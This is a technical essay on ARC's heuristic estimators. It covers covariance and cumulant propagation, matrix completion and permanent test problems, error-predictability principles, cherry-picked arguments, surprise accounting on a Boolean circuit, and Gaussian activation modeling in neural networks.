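Christiano and colleagues expect that some readers will accept the n² running time and see no serious problem. Their reply is that the same failure occurs with higher cumulants, where they know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown. Consider a single variable X with mean 0, variance 1, third cumulant 0, fourth cumulant 100 and fifth cumulant 0. The sixth is not on the list, so cumulant propagation sets it to zero. The partition formula gives

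E[X⁴] = 100 + 3 × 1² = 103

E[X⁶] = 0 + 15 × 100 × 1 + 15 × 1³ = 1515.

The estimate for the average of (100X − X³)² is therefore

10,000 E[X²] − 200 E[X⁴] + E[X⁶] = 10,000 − 20,600 + 1515 = −9085.

The paper gives −8485 because it uses the fourth cumulant, 100, in place of the fourth moment, E[X⁴]. Correcting this makes the failure slightly worse.

The sixth cumulant cannot be close to zero. Since E[X²] = 1, E[X⁴] = 103, and E[X⁴]² ≤ E[X²] E[X⁶], E[X⁶] must be at least 103² = 10,609, and the sixth cumulant at least 9,094. A variable reaches this minimum if it equals √103 or −√103 with probability 1/206 each and is otherwise 0.

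Maximum entropy does not help this time, because no distribution attains the maximum. Among distributions with variance 1, only the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, but its fourth cumulant is 0. We can get as close to its entropy as we like, however. Let X be Gaussian with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε let it fall very near plus or minus (100/ε)^(1/4), with each sign equally likely. The rare values add about ε × 100/ε = 100 to the fourth moment, however small ε is. Their contribution to the variance is about 10√ε, which vanishes as ε shrinks, and so does their effect on the entropy. (The paper has 97 where this version has 100, which repeats the earlier slip.)

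The sixth moment of these rare values is about 1000/√ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Maximum entropy would therefore give an infinite sixth cumulant, whereas cumulant propagation uses zero. Christiano and colleagues do not think an infinite value could support a reasonable algorithm, even if one could defend it as a guess.

In other cases a maximum-entropy distribution exists but is hard to use. Suppose an estimator has the joint distribution of every set of five variables out of six and lacks only the cumulant of all six. Maximum entropy then gives a guess for the average product of the six variables, but Christiano and colleagues do not know how to approximate it in polynomial time.

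### Two layers of weighted sums

An estimator might avoid the question by never filling in missing terms, so Christiano and colleagues also pose test problems that do not assume any particular method. In the first, a linear network takes m independent Gaussian inputs z and computes m intermediate values y = Az, then m outputs x = By, where A and B are m × m matrices. The task is to estimate the variance of every output.

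Writing each variance out in full gives a sum of m³ terms. A few matrix multiplications give all m variances exactly, but Christiano and colleagues want something significantly faster. Sparse covariance propagation computes the covariances of about m pairs of intermediate values exactly and drops the rest. This takes about m² steps, roughly the time needed to read the two matrices. It can work well when, for example, each row of A is a slightly rotated copy of the row before it. Covariances then shrink exponentially with the distance between rows, so the pairs near the diagonal account for most of the sum.

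But the intermediate values can also form the chain described above, and the estimator then gives a negative variance for a row of B with alternating signs. The full sum must be positive, but the estimator has added up only about m² of its terms, and their total is negative. Estimating zero instead would mean assuming that the omitted terms exactly cancel the ones already added. The maximum-entropy rule resolves this problem for chains and trees, but the authors did not know how to generalize it. They write that if no better estimate than zero is possible, that would cast doubt on their hope that an estimator can give a reasonable answer at any stage of a calculation.

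In 2023, ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for resolving either of two related questions. The first is whether an algorithm can tell, in time roughly proportional to n × m, if m known entries of an n × n matrix, including the diagonal, have a positive semidefinite completion. The second is whether an algorithm, given a matrix A, can find a positive semidefinite matrix that agrees with about m chosen entries of AAᵀ, the covariance matrix of y = Az. AAᵀ is itself such a matrix, but the algorithm must avoid computing it in full because that is slow.

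Nobody won either prize, but ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* announced three partial awards of $500. ARC concluded that the problems were hard and probably had no simple solution that everyone had overlooked. It had wanted a running time that grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so that each extra correct digit adds a fixed amount of work. It now guessed that the best achievable time would grow as a power of the precision, which means the work multiplies with each extra digit.

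Weeks later, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented algorithms of this slower kind for both questions. They treat completion as a semidefinite program, an optimization problem over positive semidefinite matrices, for which fast solvers exist. The algorithms settle the weaker version of the questions but not the one ARC had asked. A completion also isn't necessarily a good guess. In the three-variable chain, both 0.62 and 1 complete the matrix, and choosing between them still requires a fill-in rule.

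### The permanent

The second test problem has no known efficient solution, even an approximate one. The *permanent* of an n × n matrix is the sum of all products of n entries with one entry from each row and each column. It has the same n! terms as the determinant but adds them without changing signs. If the matrix is positive semidefinite, the permanent can be written as a sum of squares, so it is never negative.

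An argument about a matrix's permanent can list some of the permanent's terms, and the estimator adds these and treats the rest as zero. For example, the 3 × 3 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else has a permanent with one term equal to 1, three equal to 1/4 and two equal to −1/8, for a total of 1.5. If the argument lists only the two negative terms, the estimate is −0.25.

This problem closely resembles estimating the average of (X₁X₂⋯Xₙ)² for jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0. That average has the same terms, each multiplied by 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ, where c is the number of cycles in the permutation that picks the entries. (Christiano and colleagues give the exponent as c, which is wrong even for n = 1.) Cumulant propagation with certain lists adds up only some of these terms, so it can also give a negative estimate.

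Christiano and colleagues know of a better estimator when applying any two of the listed permutations in either order gives the same result. In this special case, they can construct random variables whose pairwise correlations are the listed terms and apply maximum entropy to those variables. They do not know how to extend this to other lists.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* cites a 2024 result that even approximating the permanent of a positive semidefinite matrix within a factor of e^(0.577n) is NP-hard. For n = 100, that factor is about 10²⁵. So an efficient estimator almost certainly cannot be close to the truth on all such matrices. The test problem is less demanding because a heuristic estimator only has to make reasonable use of the terms it receives, although "reasonable" is difficult to define.

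### Errors that an estimator could predict

A negative estimate for a square is clearly too low. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* argues for a general rule against such errors, the *principle of unpredictable errors*. An estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it could use the prediction to correct its estimate.

The paper illustrates this with the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no information about the digits, a reasonable estimate of their sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. Once all twenty digits are known, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. At each stage the next digit will probably change the estimate, but there is no reason to expect an increase more than a decrease.

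*Iterated estimation*, mentioned earlier, is one formal version of the principle. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a part of it, then

Ẽ(Ẽ(Y, Π), Π′) = Ẽ(Y, Π′).

After the first digit, for example, the estimate of what the estimate will be after the second digit should be 90.5. *Error orthogonality* extends the requirement to other quantities. If Π₁ and Π₂ are also parts of Π, then

Ẽ((Y − Ẽ(Y, Π)) × Ẽ(X, Π₁), Π₂) = 0.

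An estimate of another quantity X should not help predict the error in the estimate of Y. Otherwise, adding a multiple of the estimate of X to the estimate of Y would improve the estimate of Y.

Both conditions concern an estimator's predictions of its own output, which causes two problems. An estimator could detect questions of this form and return the required answer as a special case, without giving more reasonable estimates on other questions. The conditions also do little to constrain estimates for simple inputs, because even the simplest equation they imply contains the estimator's own code.

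The paper therefore tries an external standard called *accuracy*. It replaces the outer estimate with an average over a chosen distribution of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a quantity X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) X] = 0,

where Y now ranges over that distribution. This holds exactly when adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce the mean squared error. Suppose that Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent standard Gaussians. The estimator 3b has the correct average, and its error is uncorrelated with its output. It is not accurate with respect to a, however, and adding 2a makes it perfect.

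We can combine arguments by treating the estimate from each one as a predictor and using linear regression to find the best weighted sum. This sum is accurate with respect to every predictor and to itself. The paper tests whether an estimator could compute the weights.

### Merging partial sums

The first test is to estimate the average product of n jointly Gaussian variables with mean 0. By the partition formula, this average is a sum over all ways of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term is a product of n/2 covariances. Twenty variables have 654,729,075 such pairings. An argument is a choice of some of these pairings, and the estimator adds up their terms.

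In the test distribution, the covariances are independent standard Gaussians, and the variances are large enough to make the covariance matrix valid. Treating omitted terms as zero then works well for a single argument. These terms average zero and are uncorrelated with the listed ones, so the partial sum has the correct average and rescaling cannot improve it.

Two arguments are hard to combine when each is a short formula describing exponentially many pairings, because the estimator can't feasibly list the pairings and take their union. For example, dividing the variables into groups of four and pairing them within each group gives 3^(n/4) pairings, and the estimator can sum their terms by multiplying n/4 short expressions. Adding two such partial sums counts any shared pairings twice. If each has N pairings and they share M of them, regression multiplies the total by N/(N + M), which is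 1 when they share none and 1/2 when they are identical.

So the estimator needs M, and *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* proves that computing M is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The proof builds one argument whose pairings represent all settings of the formula's variables and another whose pairings represent ways of satisfying every clause, so the pairings they share correspond exactly to the solutions. This rules out an efficient linear merge, unless such counting problems can be solved efficiently. The paper conjectures that no other efficient merge would be accurate either.

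The estimator can sometimes merge two arguments approximately by drawing random pairings from one and checking how many belong to the other. The paper proves that this works in polynomial time if the predictors are not too strongly correlated. But two huge sets that differ by a single pairing can require exponentially many samples. A different form of regression would probably avoid this problem, but its errors would depend on the estimator's own output. It is still unknown whether an efficient approximate merge exists in general.

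### Merging estimates of a permanent

The second test uses permanents of matrices with independent standard Gaussian entries. Each term of a permanent takes one entry per row, all from different columns. Treating the choice of column as independent from row to row gives the estimate

R = (n!/nⁿ) × the product of the row sums.

Exchanging rows and columns gives a second estimate, C. A third, T, treats all n entries as independent draws from the whole matrix, so it equals n! times the nth power of the average entry.

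Regression can combine these three, but the result is a positive multiple of R + C minus a positive multiple of T, which can be negative even when every entry of the matrix is nonnegative. For example, if a 3 × 3 matrix has a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, R and C are both 0 and T is positive, so the combined estimate is negative, while the true permanent is 0.

For matrices without negative entries, a more natural merge is RC/T. It starts from T, multiplies by R/T to account for the entries being in different rows, and then multiplies by C/T to account for the different columns. When the entries are all 0 or 1, we can derive this formula from the rule that gave 0.81 in the three-variable chain. In both cases, two quantities are each related to a third, and we assume that the parts of them that the third doesn't explain are unrelated. RC/T is never negative, but it fails the accuracy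 conditions, which favor weighted sums over products and ratios.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* concludes that accuracy does not adequately replace the original conditions. In addition to the two tests, it argues that accuracy depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution, whereas the estimator is supposed to reason about one particular quantity from the arguments it is given. The paper keeps the informal principle but offers no formal version that its authors find satisfactory.

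According to ARC's summary of the paper, most of this work dates from 2023, and in 2024 ARC turned mainly to learning models of the statistics of a network's internal values. If such a model is a valid probability distribution, it assigns a value to every covariance, and no square can have a negative average under it. Choosing the model then includes choosing the fill-in rule.

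## A Boolean circuit: scoring an argument in bits

A fill-in rule determines what the estimator does with a list of correlations, but someone still has to choose the list. Accuracy alone is not enough to compare two lists. In the earlier circuit for (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂), the empty list and the complete list both give the true average of 0, while tracking only the route through z₁ gives 1. Ranking by accuracy therefore puts the empty list equal with the complete one and the z₁ list below both, even though the relationships in the z₁ list are real.

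The tied lists are not equally good. If we hold z₂ at 0, the circuit computes z₁², which averages 1. The complete list now gives 1, because z₂ no longer varies and only the route through z₁ contributes. The empty list still gives 0. Scoring by accuracy is also impractical because it requires the true average, which would make an estimate unnecessary.

### Cherry-picked arguments

Someone who chooses pairs to mislead can cause much larger errors in a bigger circuit. Suppose a circuit multiplies the sum of 100 inputs by a second sum in which 50 of the same inputs are subtracted. Each input contributes +1 or −1 to the average output, and the true average is 0. By choosing which inputs to connect, that person can make the estimate any whole number from −50 to 50, even though every contribution counted is real.

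Christiano and colleagues study the problem without a circuit. They take a quantity that is a sum of many terms, and an estimator that guesses 0 for each term until an argument computes it exactly. One of their examples is

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …,

where each f(x) is +1 or −1 with equal probability and s is between 1/2 and 1. For s = 2/3, the variance of X is about 3.6, so X is almost certainly finite and usually within a few units of 0. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the negative ones. However many terms the estimator has already seen, a selector can present more positive terms and push the estimate as high as they like.

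The problem is less severe in finite sums, but it remains. With 10,000 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01, the total has a standard deviation of 1, yet the positive terms alone add up to about 50. The estimate becomes reliable only when the estimator has computed a large fraction of all the terms.

Christiano and colleagues show that a debate, in which one selector tries to raise the estimate and another tries to lower it in alternating turns, does not always fix this problem. Let f(x) be 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so that it still averages 0. On each turn, a selector presents the largest remaining term on their side. There are twice as many negative terms as positive ones, so by the time the first selector has used all the positive terms up to position N, the second has reached only about N/2. The estimate therefore omits the negative terms between N/2 and N, whose total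 grows without limit as N increases. For s = 2/3, the estimate is about 60 after a million turns each, although the standard deviation of X is only about 2.7.

The debate fails because both sides get the same number of turns, but an accurate estimate needs twice as many terms from one side as from the other. Christiano and colleagues add that a variant of the example makes the debate swing back and forth forever.

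Proven limits on the answer don't help either. Take the original sum with s = 2/3 and clip it, so that values above 1 become 1 and values below −1 become −1. A selector presents terms that total less than −100. The remaining terms have a standard deviation of at most 1.9, so the estimator treats the clipped value as almost certainly −1. A second selector then presents enough positive terms to bring the total above 100, and the estimate moves close to 1. This can continue indefinitely because neither selector runs out of terms.

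To correct for selection, an estimator would have to account for how its arguments were chosen. If someone picked an argument to make the estimate as high as possible, that choice implies they found nothing stronger. Heuristic estimators, as Christiano and colleagues define them, ignore this information. They still consider an estimate reasonable when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments, and they suspect that only "poorly behaved" quantities allow this kind of endless manipulation. They concede that the whole project would be in question if arbitrary quantities allowed it too. ARC now hopes to obtain its arguments by monitoring a model's training, which would at least make their origin known.

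### An early score, and the exhaustive check

The 2022 paper also has a first attempt at scoring arguments. If φ is a statement and π an argument about it, the score is

log Ẽ(φ, π) − |π|,

where Ẽ(φ, π) is the probability that the estimator gives φ after seeing π, and |π| is the argument's length. Higher scores are better. The formula resembles the usual way to evaluate a hypothesis in Bayesian statistics, which adds the log of its prior probability to the log of the probability it gives the data.

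The length term stops exhaustive checking from improving the score. Suppose a circuit with 8 input bits outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs. If we treat each output as a fair coin toss, the probability of this is 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the empty argument scores −256 − 0 = −256. (For n input bits, the paper gives the probability as 2⁻ⁿ, but its reasoning implies 2 to the power −2ⁿ.) An argument that runs the circuit on every input raises the probability to 1 but has 256 steps, so it scores 0 − 256 = −256, the same as the empty argument.

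Christiano and colleagues consider the exhaustive check a valid but bad explanation, because it replaces the question of why the circuit always outputs 1 with the question of why 256 separate steps all came out the same way. They also call the formula unreasonable in its current form, because it penalizes a routine step as much as a coincidence.

They nevertheless use it to conjecture how good an explanation should exist. For every true statement φ, and every misleading argument π⁻ that someone might present, there should be a reply π⁺ such that

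|π⁺| − log Ẽ(φ, π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ,

where δ is a constant. Consider a circuit with 100 inputs and a few thousand gates that always outputs 1. An exhaustive check takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but the conjecture implies an explanation that costs little more than a description of the circuit.

A counting argument gives a reason to expect this. There are at most 2ᵏ statements of k bits. If an estimator is well calibrated, fewer than one in 2ᵏ of the statements it gives a probability below 2⁻ᵏ should be true, so we expect at most one of them to be true. A true statement that stayed this improbable whatever anyone argued would be a very rare accident. The term |π⁻| allows for cherry-picking, since a long misleading argument may need a long reply, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that it fully solves the problem.

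### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from 2024, turns the early score into a method for counting bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. An explanation's total score has two parts, and a lower total is better. The first part counts the free choices in the explanation, or how many times it "worked out" for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the fact remains given the explanation.

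ARC compares the two parts of the total surprise to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound. ARC had supported a project by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small trained transformer. Checking every input gave the tightest bound but made the proof very long. The shortest proof established only that the accuracy was at least 0%. Proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length, which ARC took as evidence that shorter proofs explain more. Both parts of the total surprise are in bits, so we can add them, but we can't add proof length and tightness because they have different units.

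ARC's worked example is a circuit with 8 input bits and 15 gates, each either AND or OR. Seven gates form a tree that combines the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value remains. Another seven form a second tree on the same inputs. A final OR gate combines the two trees, and NOT gates flip some values along the way. The arrangement looks random, yet the circuit always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, this fact has a surprise of 256 bits.

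The simplest explanation is that the last gate is an OR. For random inputs, an OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. The total is 107.25 bits, less than half of the original, although the explanation is far from a proof.

The next pattern is in the NOT gates. Each tree has 15 places where a NOT could appear, counting the connection to the final gate. At the eight places next to the inputs, one tree has a NOT exactly where the other does not, while the trees agree at the seven later places. This gives 15 pairs of corresponding values to track, each using 1 bit. Next to the inputs, the two values in a pair are always opposite, so their correlation is −1.

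ARC reports that the correlation halves with each layer of gates. Its rough reason is that two corresponding gates preserve the correlation if one is an AND and the other an OR, and eliminate it if they are the same type. ARC leaves the precise argument as an exercise, which we can do with a little algebra. Score TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1. A gate with inputs a and b then outputs

g = ½[a + b + τ(ab − 1)],

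where τ is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. Write a′, b′ and g′ for the corresponding values in the other tree. Nobody has yet pointed out a pattern in the gate types, so we presume that they are independent coin tosses, and every term that contains a τ averages 0. The values a and b′ come from different inputs, so their product also averages 0, as does that of b and a′. This leaves

E[gg′] = ¼(E[aa′] + E[bb′]),

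which is half the correlation of the previous layer. After three layers, the two inputs to the final gate have a correlation of −1/8. They are both FALSE with probability (1 − 1/8)/4, or about 0.219, so the final gate outputs TRUE with probability 0.78125. The remaining surprise falls to 91.17 bits, but the explanation now costs 16 bits, for a total of 107.17. The 15 extra bits have saved only slightly more than they cost.

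The last pattern is that wherever one tree has an AND, the other has an OR. Specifying this takes 7 more bits. By De Morgan's laws, swapping AND with OR and flipping all the inputs flips the output, so one tree always computes the opposite of the other. One of the two is always TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE. No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

| Explanation | Its own surprise | Surprise remaining | Total |
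|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| final OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| final OR, NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| final OR, gate types | 8 | 106.25 | 114.25 |
| final OR, NOT pattern, gate types | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The fourth row is not in ARC's example, but it follows from the same method. If we know the gate types are opposite but nothing about the NOT gates, the two inputs to the final gate are as likely to agree as to disagree, so the 7 bits save nothing. Combined with the NOT pattern, the same 7 bits save 91. Tracking smaller pieces does not help either. For example, tracking the four pairs on one path from an input to the final gate takes 4 bits and saves less than 2. A search that added pairs one at a time and kept only those that saved more bits than they took would stop at 107.25 bits.

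### When to stop looking

A better explanation than this 23-bit one might exist. To judge whether to expect one, ARC suggests comparing the total with the amount of optimization that went into producing the fact. The designer of this circuit chose the first tree at random, built the second as its exact opposite, and joined them with an OR. This fixed 7 gate types, 15 NOT positions and the final gate, which is 23 binary choices. About one random circuit in 8.4 million (2²³) would have this pattern. The explanation accounts for all of this optimization, so there is no reason to expect one with a lower total unless the random choices happened to contain a further pattern.

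ARC applies the same standard to a network that has memorized facts. A lookup table is a poor explanation of the network's behavior if the network also generalizes, because an explanation that uses the general pattern will probably have a lower total. If no such explanation exists, the table is good enough. If a circuit computes a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation may be one that treats its output as random.

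In the Boolean example, we already know that the output is TRUE on all 256 inputs. For a realistic model, we would usually know only how it behaves on a sample, such as a million runs without a harmful output. We could look for the explanation of the sampled behavior that takes the fewest bits and use it to estimate what happens on other inputs. In the Boolean circuit, the 23-bit explanation would probably still be the best one for the weaker claim that the output is TRUE on at least 99% of inputs, and it shows that the output is TRUE on all of them.

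The best explanation then depends on the sample size. With N sampled inputs, the total for the final OR gate alone is 1 + 0.415N bits, while the total for the full explanation is 23 bits whatever the value of N. The full explanation gives the shorter total only when N is at least 54. With fewer samples, we would choose the OR gate alone and conclude that the circuit outputs TRUE three quarters of the time.

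An argument with a low total can also omit parts of the mechanism that cancel. In the circuit for (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂), the empty list and the complete list both give the correct average, so any penalty for length favors the empty one. That is reasonable if we only want to explain why the average is 0. But someone who wants to detect when a network starts to behave differently needs to know about both canceling parts, since the empty list gives the wrong average as soon as one of them stops contributing.

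### Three measures of an argument's cost

In the Boolean circuit, we can measure an explanation in bits by counting its yes-or-no choices. It is less clear how many bits to assign to a list of tracked pairs, and forum discussion of ARC's proposal has produced three interpretations.

One is *description length*, the number of bits needed to write the argument down. The simplest version counts 1 bit for each tracked pair. The average of the six-node circuit from earlier depends on three of its 21 pairs, so an argument that tracks those three comes to 3 bits. Specifying which pairs are tracked takes more: 21 bits with a yes-or-no entry for every pair, or about 10.4 bits to pick out one of the 1,330 possible sets of three. In a circuit with 1,000 nodes, naming a single pair takes about 19 bits.

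A deeper objection is that description length depends on what is already built into the estimator. We could build an estimator with a switch between mean propagation and full covariance propagation. The argument "track every pair" would be 1 bit long, however large the circuit. For the Boolean circuit, we could build an estimator with a switch for testing all the inputs, which would explain the constant output in a total of 1 bit. This beats ARC's explanation only because the estimator contains the information missing from the argument.

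ARC's own count also depends on such a choice. ARC counts 1 bit for the final OR because it considers only circuits made of AND and OR gates, each equally likely. If all 16 functions of two bits were equally likely, the OR would take 4 bits. The formula for total surprise doesn't determine which class of circuits to use.

A second measure is *information gain*, which depends on how much an argument changes the estimator's probabilities. Let q be the distribution the estimator assigns by default, with all values independent, and p the distribution it assigns after seeing the argument. The cost is the average of

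log₂(p(x)/q(x))

over the actual values x. By default, a pair of gates in the Boolean circuit has four equally likely combinations of types. Learning that the types are opposite leaves two, so the probability of the actual combination rises from 1/4 to 1/2, and the gain is 1 bit. Seven pairs give 7 bits, the same as the description length.

The two measures differ for lists of covariances. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the information gain from tracking their covariance is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²). This is about 0.2 bits for a correlation of 0.5, 1.2 bits for 0.9, and 2.8 bits for 0.99. Weak correlations therefore add almost nothing to the information gain, but they add as much to the description length as strong ones.

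In the six-node circuit, s = 1 + z₂, so the correlation between s and z₂ is exactly 1 and the information gain is infinite. The list of three pairs that gives the correct average has a different problem. It leaves out the covariance of t and z₂, so even if we supply all the variances, the covariance matrix of z₂, s and t has a determinant of −1. No distribution has such a matrix, so there is no p to put in the formula.

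It is also uncertain whether information gain measures surprise. One attempt to derive it from description length assumes that the arguments are written in an ideal code, where every extra bit of argument saves exactly one bit in describing the data. The two measures then agree, but the combined length of the argument and the data description is the same for every argument, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. Repeated attempts to formalize the connection had failed, according to the proposal to use information gain.

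The third measure is *computational cost*, the work it takes to run the estimator with the argument. Each tracked covariance adds to the work. This measure also covers whatever the designer has built into the estimator, so switches no longer provide a way to cheat. Turning on full covariance propagation takes as much work as tracking every pair, and testing the Boolean circuit on all its inputs takes 256 runs.

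For the six-node circuit, the measures compare as follows. The last column counts the means and covariances that the estimator computes.

| Tracked set | Estimate | Description length (1 bit per pair) | Information gain | Values computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| the three pairs | 1 | 3 | undefined | 9 |
| all 21 pairs | 1 | 21 | infinite | 27 |

Computation is not measured in bits, however, so adding it to the remaining surprise requires a conversion rate that nobody has justified. One suggestion is to use description length or information gain to choose an argument for a given estimator, and computation to compare estimators. ARC's later work on wide random networks avoids the need for a conversion rate by comparing the errors of methods that use the same amount of computation.

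### Continuous outputs and point estimates

The other term in the total, the surprise given the explanation, is also hard to define outside the Boolean example. If a network's inputs are continuous, there are infinitely many of them, so we cannot add up the surprise over every input as ARC does for the 256 cases. We could use a sample, but the sample size would again determine how long an argument is worth making.

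With continuous outputs, any exact value has probability zero, so we have to compute surprise from a probability density, which depends on the unit of measurement. Recording a length in millimeters instead of meters divides the density by 1,000 and adds about 10 bits of surprise to every observation. The change is the same for every argument, so it doesn't affect which argument has the lowest total. But because the total depends on the choice of unit, we can't compare it with the amount of optimization to decide when to stop looking.

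Sparse covariance propagation is also hard to score because it estimates the average with a single number rather than a probability distribution. To express its error in bits, we have to add a spread around the estimate. If we use a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, an error of 1 adds 0.72/σ² bits. In the six-node circuit, tracking three pairs removes an error of exactly 1. Listing those pairs takes 3 bits, at 1 bit per pair, so tracking them lowers the total if σ is 0.1, where it saves 72 bits, but not if σ is 1, where it saves only 0.72 bits.

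## A network's activations: searching for the covariances that matter

Covariances enter a neural network's calculation differently from that of an arithmetic circuit. Each layer of a plain feed-forward network takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, called *activations*, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Such a network never multiplies two activations together, so their covariance matters through the variance of a weighted sum:

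Var(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂) = w₁² Var(a₁) + w₂² Var(a₂) + 2w₁w₂ Cov(a₁, a₂).

The variance in turn affects the average after the nonlinearity. If a sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its ReLU averages about 0.4σ.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes *layer-by-layer activation modeling*, which applies covariance propagation to a network's activations. The method starts with a Gaussian distribution for the inputs and computes the means and covariances of the first layer's activations. These activations are usually not Gaussian, but the method approximates them with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances. It then passes this Gaussian through the second layer, fits another, and continues to the output. Each fit is the best Gaussian approximation as measured by *KL divergence*, the extra surprise from using an approximate distribution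 in place of the true one.

For a small example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard Gaussian inputs, and let

a = ReLU(x₁), b = ReLU(0.9x₁ + 0.436x₂), output = ReLU(a − b).

The activations a and b each have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, and their covariance is 0.296. If we set the covariance to zero, a − b has a variance of 0.682, and the estimated average output is 0.329. If we track the covariance, the variance of a − b falls to 0.090 and the estimate falls to 0.120, closer to the true average of 0.089. The remaining error comes from treating a − b as Gaussian.

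### Refitting a Gaussian at every layer

If the activations have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the layer has weights A and constants b, the weighted sums have means Aμ + b and covariance matrix AΣAᵀ. A short formula also gives the mean of a ReLU. The covariance of two ReLUs is harder to compute and depends on a two-dimensional integral. Wu considers evaluating the integral numerically or applying the ReLUs one at a time and refitting the Gaussian after each. He prefers the numerical method because the extra refits add error and a two-dimensional problem is small enough to explore thoroughly.

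In *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, Kuang and Lin (2026) derived exact formulas for ReLU and four other nonlinear functions, in terms of the standard one- and two-variable normal distributions. They also proved an error bound for smooth nonlinear functions, which exclude ReLU. If the spread of the inputs shrinks by a factor of 10, the bound shrinks by a factor of 10,000, whereas the error from replacing each layer with a linear approximation generally shrinks by a factor of only 100.

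The final estimate can be inexact even when the formula for each step is exact. For Gaussian inputs, the sums entering the first hidden layer are Gaussian, but *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) notes that this is only an approximation in later layers. Kuang and Lin give an example where the approximation fails badly. A hidden value is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next layer outputs α if that value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the true output is always 0. The fitted Gaussian has mean 1 and variance 1, so it exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%. The estimated average output is therefore 0.023α, and the error grows without bound as α increases. Tracking more covariances cannot help in this example because there is only one hidden value.

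Errors also build up with depth. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) reviews similar methods for networks whose weights are uncertain. It reports that one of them gives a significantly distorted output distribution after five layers, and competitive benchmark results only for networks of one or two layers. That method takes time proportional to the cube of the layer's width when it tracks all covariances, and proportional to the width when it ignores them.

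### Masks and what they cost

A proposal on an alignment forum treats activation modeling as a search for an argument. Each layer gets a *mask*, a table with a yes-or-no entry for each covariance. The estimator keeps a covariance if its entry is yes and sets it to zero otherwise. It always keeps the variances, so the empty argument, which keeps no covariances, models the activations in each layer as independent Gaussians.

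The objective is a version of surprise accounting. Counting 1 bit per tracked pair, the search minimizes

number of tracked pairs in all layers + (1/N) Σⱼ log₂(1/p(yⱼ)),

where y₁, …, y_N are outputs from N runs of the network on random inputs and p is the probability density that the estimator predicts with the chosen masks. A second version replaces the first term with information gain.

The search therefore needs sampled outputs, although the estimator itself uses only the weights, the input distribution and the finished mask. This is a weakness when estimating the probability of rare behavior. Including a covariance that matters only for an output missing from the sample does not lower the score, so the search does not favor including it.

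The objective also rewards an accurate estimate of the variance. Suppose the output is u − v, where u and v are Gaussian activations with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The average output is 0 whether or not we track their covariance. But tracking it lowers the estimated variance of the output from 2 to the true value of 0.2. This reduces the surprise by 1.01 bits per output, which is just enough to justify tracking the pair. With a correlation of 0.8, the reduction would be only 0.58 bits, which is not enough. If we summed the surprise over the N outputs instead of averaging it, a sample of two would be enough to justify tracking the pair in both cases.

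Some masks have no score because they give a covariance matrix that no distribution can have, as the three-pair list does in the six-node circuit. The only masks that always avoid this problem are those that divide the activations into separate groups and track every pair within each group.

### Searching for a mask

A layer with 1,000 activations has 499,500 pairs to choose from, not counting the variances, which are always present. There are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose ten pairs, and the total number of masks has about 150,000 digits. The forum proposal includes no search algorithm for masks and no experiments with them, so the following calculations only illustrate how a search might go.

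One way is to rank the pairs by their effect on the estimate. For a single ReLU whose input has mean μ and standard deviation σ, adding the covariance of aⱼ and aₖ changes the estimated average by about

wⱼwₖ Cov(aⱼ, aₖ) φ(μ/σ)/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density. In the example with a − b, this formula predicts a change of −0.143, while the actual change is −0.209. For a deep network, we could differentiate the final estimate with respect to every mask entry at once, by the same method that computes gradients in training. But this requires the values of all the covariances, so it would help us find a short explanation without making the first calculation any cheaper.

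Ranking can also miss pairs that matter only in combination. The six-node circuit from earlier needed three pairs, (z₂, z₂), (s, z₂) and (t, s). If we replace the yes-or-no entries with weights m₁, m₂ and m₃ between 0 and 1, and multiply each covariance by its weight, the estimate is

m₁m₂m₃.

If the search starts from the empty list, raising any one pair's weight has no effect on the estimate, so all three pairs tie for last. If it starts from the complete list, removing any one pair changes the estimate from 1 to 0, so they all tie for first.

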